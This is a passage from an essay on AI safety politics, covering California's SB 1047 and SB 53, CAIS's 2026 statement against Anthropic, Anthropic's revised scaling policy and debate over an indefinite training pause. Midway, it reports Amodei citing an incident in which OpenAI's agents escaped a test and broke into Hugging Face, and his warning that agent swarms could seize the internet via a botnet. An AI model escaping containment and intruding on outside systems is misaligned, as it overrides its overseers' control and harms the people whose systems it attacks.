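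They could still suffer indirectly, because many built products on free models from large companies, particularly Meta's Llama. Meta said developers would be less likely to release such models, for fear of being held responsible for everything other people did with them. The sponsors had good answers to part of this. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stated that open-source users' downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Someone who spent enough on fine-tuning a model would also legally become its developer.

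But the original developer still had to account for cheap modifications. Its protocol had to address the possibility that users would strip out the safeguards, which is easy once they have a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For a model able to help with a biological weapon, taking reasonable care might well have meant not releasing the weights. The bill's supporters could say that was the law's purpose, but Meta was right that the law would burden open models more.

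Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models did take the lead among open models, even though the bill did not become law.

Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". He pointed out that President Biden's executive order already led most companies to test their models, and that a law would remain in force even if a later president cancelled the order. President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

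### Gray Swan

Opponents also questioned Hendrycks's motives. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded, launched publicly with tools for assessing the risks of AI systems. Critics pointed out that SB 1047 would require developers to hire outside auditors and that Gray Swan might become one. Hendrycks could therefore profit from a bill sponsored by the lobbying arm of the organisation he directed.

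Hendrycks gave up his equity in Gray Swan. He told TechCrunch that he did so to send a clear signal, and he challenged the billionaire investors who opposed AI safety to do the same. The challenge had some force, since the venture capital firms fighting the bill had far more money at stake than he did. But he did have a conflict of interest, because he held a stake in a safety company while CAIS campaigned for a law that would create customers for it. He had refused equity at xAI precisely to avoid such questions. There is no sign that the stake shaped the bill, and CAIS had argued for testing AI models long before Gray Swan existed. Still, by giving up the stake only after the criticism, he made it easier for opponents to allege self-interest in the middle of the campaign.

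### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. By August, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto it, and the later votes were closer. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 41 to 9, Ghaffary (2024) reported that evening. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour, probably because Assembly members may add their votes after the count. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

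Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with the sponsors that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. He wrote that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

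The first objection implies a broader bill and the second a narrower one. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter thezvi that he did not believe Newsom wanted stricter rules for small models, and argued that a more comprehensive bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. Newsom's point about high-risk settings also has a weakness, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone uses it, including in an ordinary chatbot. Wiener complained that the governor's office had offered none of these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

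### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California sponsored the bill with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund did not sponsor it this time. Calvin, who had joined Encode after leaving the Action Fund, worked on the bill there.

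According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law contains no shutdown requirement, mandatory audit or new liability for catastrophes. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024.

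In July 2024, Anthropic proposed that companies publish plans, tell the truth about them and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. SB 53 enacted the first two requirements but not liability, the central element of the proposal. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, shortly before the final votes. Amodei later said that the company had withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

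OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already accepted federal or European ones. That month, as part of its legal battle with Musk, it also subpoenaed Calvin for his private messages about the bill. Calvin called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that Encode had intervened in the case on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. An interest in Encode's funding would not readily explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill.

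The companies disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This makes its argument against SB 1047 look worse, because it had told Wiener that federal rules should replace state ones and was now proposing a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic opposed a Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would favour it. In 2023 critics had accused the extinction statement's signatories of much the same thing.

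Leading the Future, an election fund opposed to strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta put $20 million into its own fund for California's state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement, but less than three years later OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposing sides of the debate over how to respond to the risk.

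## The break with the companies in autumn 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It was almost as short as CAIS's sentence, but it demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio, who had signed CAIS's statement in 2023, signed this one too. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist.

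Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the call for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would have prohibited what OpenAI, for one, openly said it was trying to build, though it would not have affected anything their companies were selling, since no model in 2025 was superintelligent. The 22-word statement of 2023 had not called for prohibiting anything.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI could do. He accused the labs of gambling with everyone's lives.

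Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger responded to the resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the danger at above 10 percent within ten years. He posted that estimate publicly, whereas in 2023 Hendrycks had described executives who voiced such fears only in private.

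Amodei followed on 12 September with a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026), the essay argued that AI development was advancing at an unsafe pace. Amodei wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, but he did not ask it to stop training them. His most concrete warning drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

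Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). OpenAI also postponed its plans to go public, according to the headline of NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Trent, a hostile commentator, thought that Anthropic was using existential risk as marketing and that slowing "the frontier" would protect it from competitors. Critics made the same marketing charge in 2023, and it has the same limits now. The argument about competitors is stronger, because if every lab slows down together, they tend to keep their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. Still, Amodei had named something that his own company should do less of, which the extinction statement did not do.

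CAIS wrote in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk had surged in the days after Coxon's post and that the executives' calls had increased it further (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). There had been little sign of a similar public response to the 2023 statement.

Hendrycks published his own essay that week. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarians believe that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter whose. If AIs can be happy, and computers can run far more of them than the number of people the Earth can feed, then a universe of happy AIs could contain more well-being than any human future. Someone who believes this has less reason to regard human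 extinction as the worst possible outcome, and may accept a risk of it that almost everyone else would refuse.

The argument works only for a utilitarian who is fairly confident that AIs would feel something. One who is less confident has a strong reason for caution, because if unfeeling machines replaced humanity, there would be no well-being at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should care far more about reaching an advanced future safely than about reaching it soon. Competition can also explain why companies race, without any appeal to philosophy. Hendrycks himself called competitive pressure the largest risk factor in 2023, which put the blame on the lab leaders' situation and left room for advising them. The essay instead blames what some people in the labs believe, and it is harder to see what an outside adviser could do about that.

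### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS released its statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is 69 words long and begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories write that Anthropic warns such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" yet "races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

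The text was kept short, as CAIS's 2023 statement had been, so that people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Three leaders of the protest group PauseAI signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement. Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists also signed.

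Soares and Verdon can hardly object to Anthropic for the same reason. Soares, who expects AI to kill everyone, can agree with the part of the statement about escaping human control, while Verdon, an accelerationist, can agree with the part about self-serving regulation. The coalition therefore agreed about Anthropic but not about policy, and the statement, like its predecessor, proposes no policy.

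Several signatories have links to the earlier campaigns. David Krueger suggested the single-sentence format in 2023. Bill McKibben also signed the 2023 statement, and Lawrence Lessig co-wrote the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, then an xAI employee, before becoming an adviser to the company. Hinton and Bengio, the best-known scientists on the 2023 list, are not among the roughly ninety people shown on the website.

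Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. By 24 November, more than 1,000 had. CAIS was at first modest about its role. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the organisation had "joined a rare coalition", although the contact addresses on the statement's website belonged to CAIS. Six days later, CAIS's newsletter described the statement as "led by CAIS".

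The timing brought publicity, but it was late for persuading investors, because banks normally collect most of the orders for a new listing before the final day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share listing on record.

### Three charges

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the three charges CAIS made in its announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

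Nobody disputes the warnings, though some of them prove little about the company's candour, because securities law requires any firm selling shares to list the risks. The charge is that the company warns about the technology while racing to build it. Anthropic has argued since its founding that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who take the danger seriously to be at the front. On that view, the warnings and the racing are consistent. But every lab can reason this way about the others, and then all of them race. Hendrycks had relied on a milder version of the same argument when he joined xAI.

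The evidence is strong for the second charge, which concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. The old version set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with promises to implement safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks.

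Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview that Futurism quoted. He said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

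Kaplan's reasoning is coherent, since the world may be no safer if one careful lab stops and four careless ones continue. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it means falling behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the new version, describes the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. It adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

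CAIS overstated its case by saying that Anthropic had weakened its pledge "quietly". Anthropic published the new policy, and its chief science officer explained it to *Time*.

The evidence for the third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more mixed. The company persuaded Wiener to soften SB 1047 in 2024, but it endorsed SB 53 and paid to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In October 2026, somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices.

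The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). "Imminent" is probably the most restrictive word in the test. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone tries to make one, and a regulator would struggle to prove in that time that a disaster was about to happen.

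*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that some described themselves as "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the text.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put into legislative language ideas the company had promoted for months, and that policymakers had wanted to see those ideas as a bill. He said it left out things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Amodei's proposals on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy at all. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be what the company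 is asking for. I think he is right, since legislators usually bargain down from a lobbyist's first draft.

The draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthropic had opposed the Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI in 2025, though that plan offered no federal rules in exchange and the draft did. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a rival federal proposal, and not clearly better than passing nothing. He still thought Anthropic could be both the best of the available companies and "insufficient to meet the moment". His verdict fits the evidence on lobbying better than CAIS's does.

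### One company, and its rivals' adviser

Hendrycks ended his advisory posts on the day CAIS released the statement. He was leading a campaign against Anthropic, but until hours before that afternoon's news he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies, as the journalist Michael Barbaro told the audience when Hendrycks appeared at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in New York.

The statement's website gives a reason for singling out Anthropic. Its introduction says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is a fair reason for a complaint about branding, since a rival such as xAI is not known for its caution.

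It is a much weaker reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", the phrase people will remember. That phrase is a judgement about safety, and Anthropic's rivals deserved it at least as much. The Future of Life Institute's July index had ranked Anthropic first and given xAI a failing grade. Hendrycks had worked with xAI for more than three years and had publicly defended it over Grok 4's missing safety report. A customer or job applicant who took the statement at face value might choose a company with a worse safety record over Anthropic.

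None of this is evidence that Hendrycks wrote the statement to help the companies he had advised. xAI and Scale paid him almost nothing, and Soares and Torres are unlikely to have been acting for Elon Musk. But CAIS presumably spent some time gathering the first signatures while he still held the posts. If he had resigned earlier, or if the statement had named several labs, the signatories would not have faced the question of whether he wrote it to help those companies.

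### An indefinite pause, with exceptions

On stage at the summit, Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan, which is close to what Hubinger had conceded in September. Hendrycks's main proposal, Constantin reported, was for every lab to pause its largest training runs indefinitely, rather than for the six months that the 2023 letter had requested.

He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. In the meantime they could make those models more reliable, fix jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and backdoors, and help patch critical infrastructure.

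A common objection to any pause is that it would delay medical advances. Hendrycks said that frontier labs other than Google put few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that some had one person or nobody working on it. This only partly answers the objection, because a general model trained for coding can still help a biologist.

He said he had changed his position because the companies had spent years blocking the narrow technical rules he used to favour. "So now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said. He also thought the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, so politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

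The fight over SB 1047 largely supports Hendrycks's account. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even though it would have let them choose their own safety tests. But it was Newsom who vetoed it, and SB 53 became law the following year. His claim holds better for strict rules than for rules in general. Hendrycks's conclusion also carries a tactical risk, because companies that could defeat a testing requirement will fight much harder against an order to stop.

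Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would need depends mostly on the size of the training runs. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and only a few companies can afford it, so inspectors could watch those sites without watching everyone. Felix Choussat has argued similarly in AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Hendrycks's essay, that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for cheat-proof technology.

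However, Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. This could be ignored during a six-month pause, but an indefinite one would have to cover smaller and smaller training runs, until inspectors were looking at universities and small start-ups, or else let the most capable models slowly improve while staying under the limit. Hendrycks's exceptions add another problem, because someone has to check that a model described as narrow really is.
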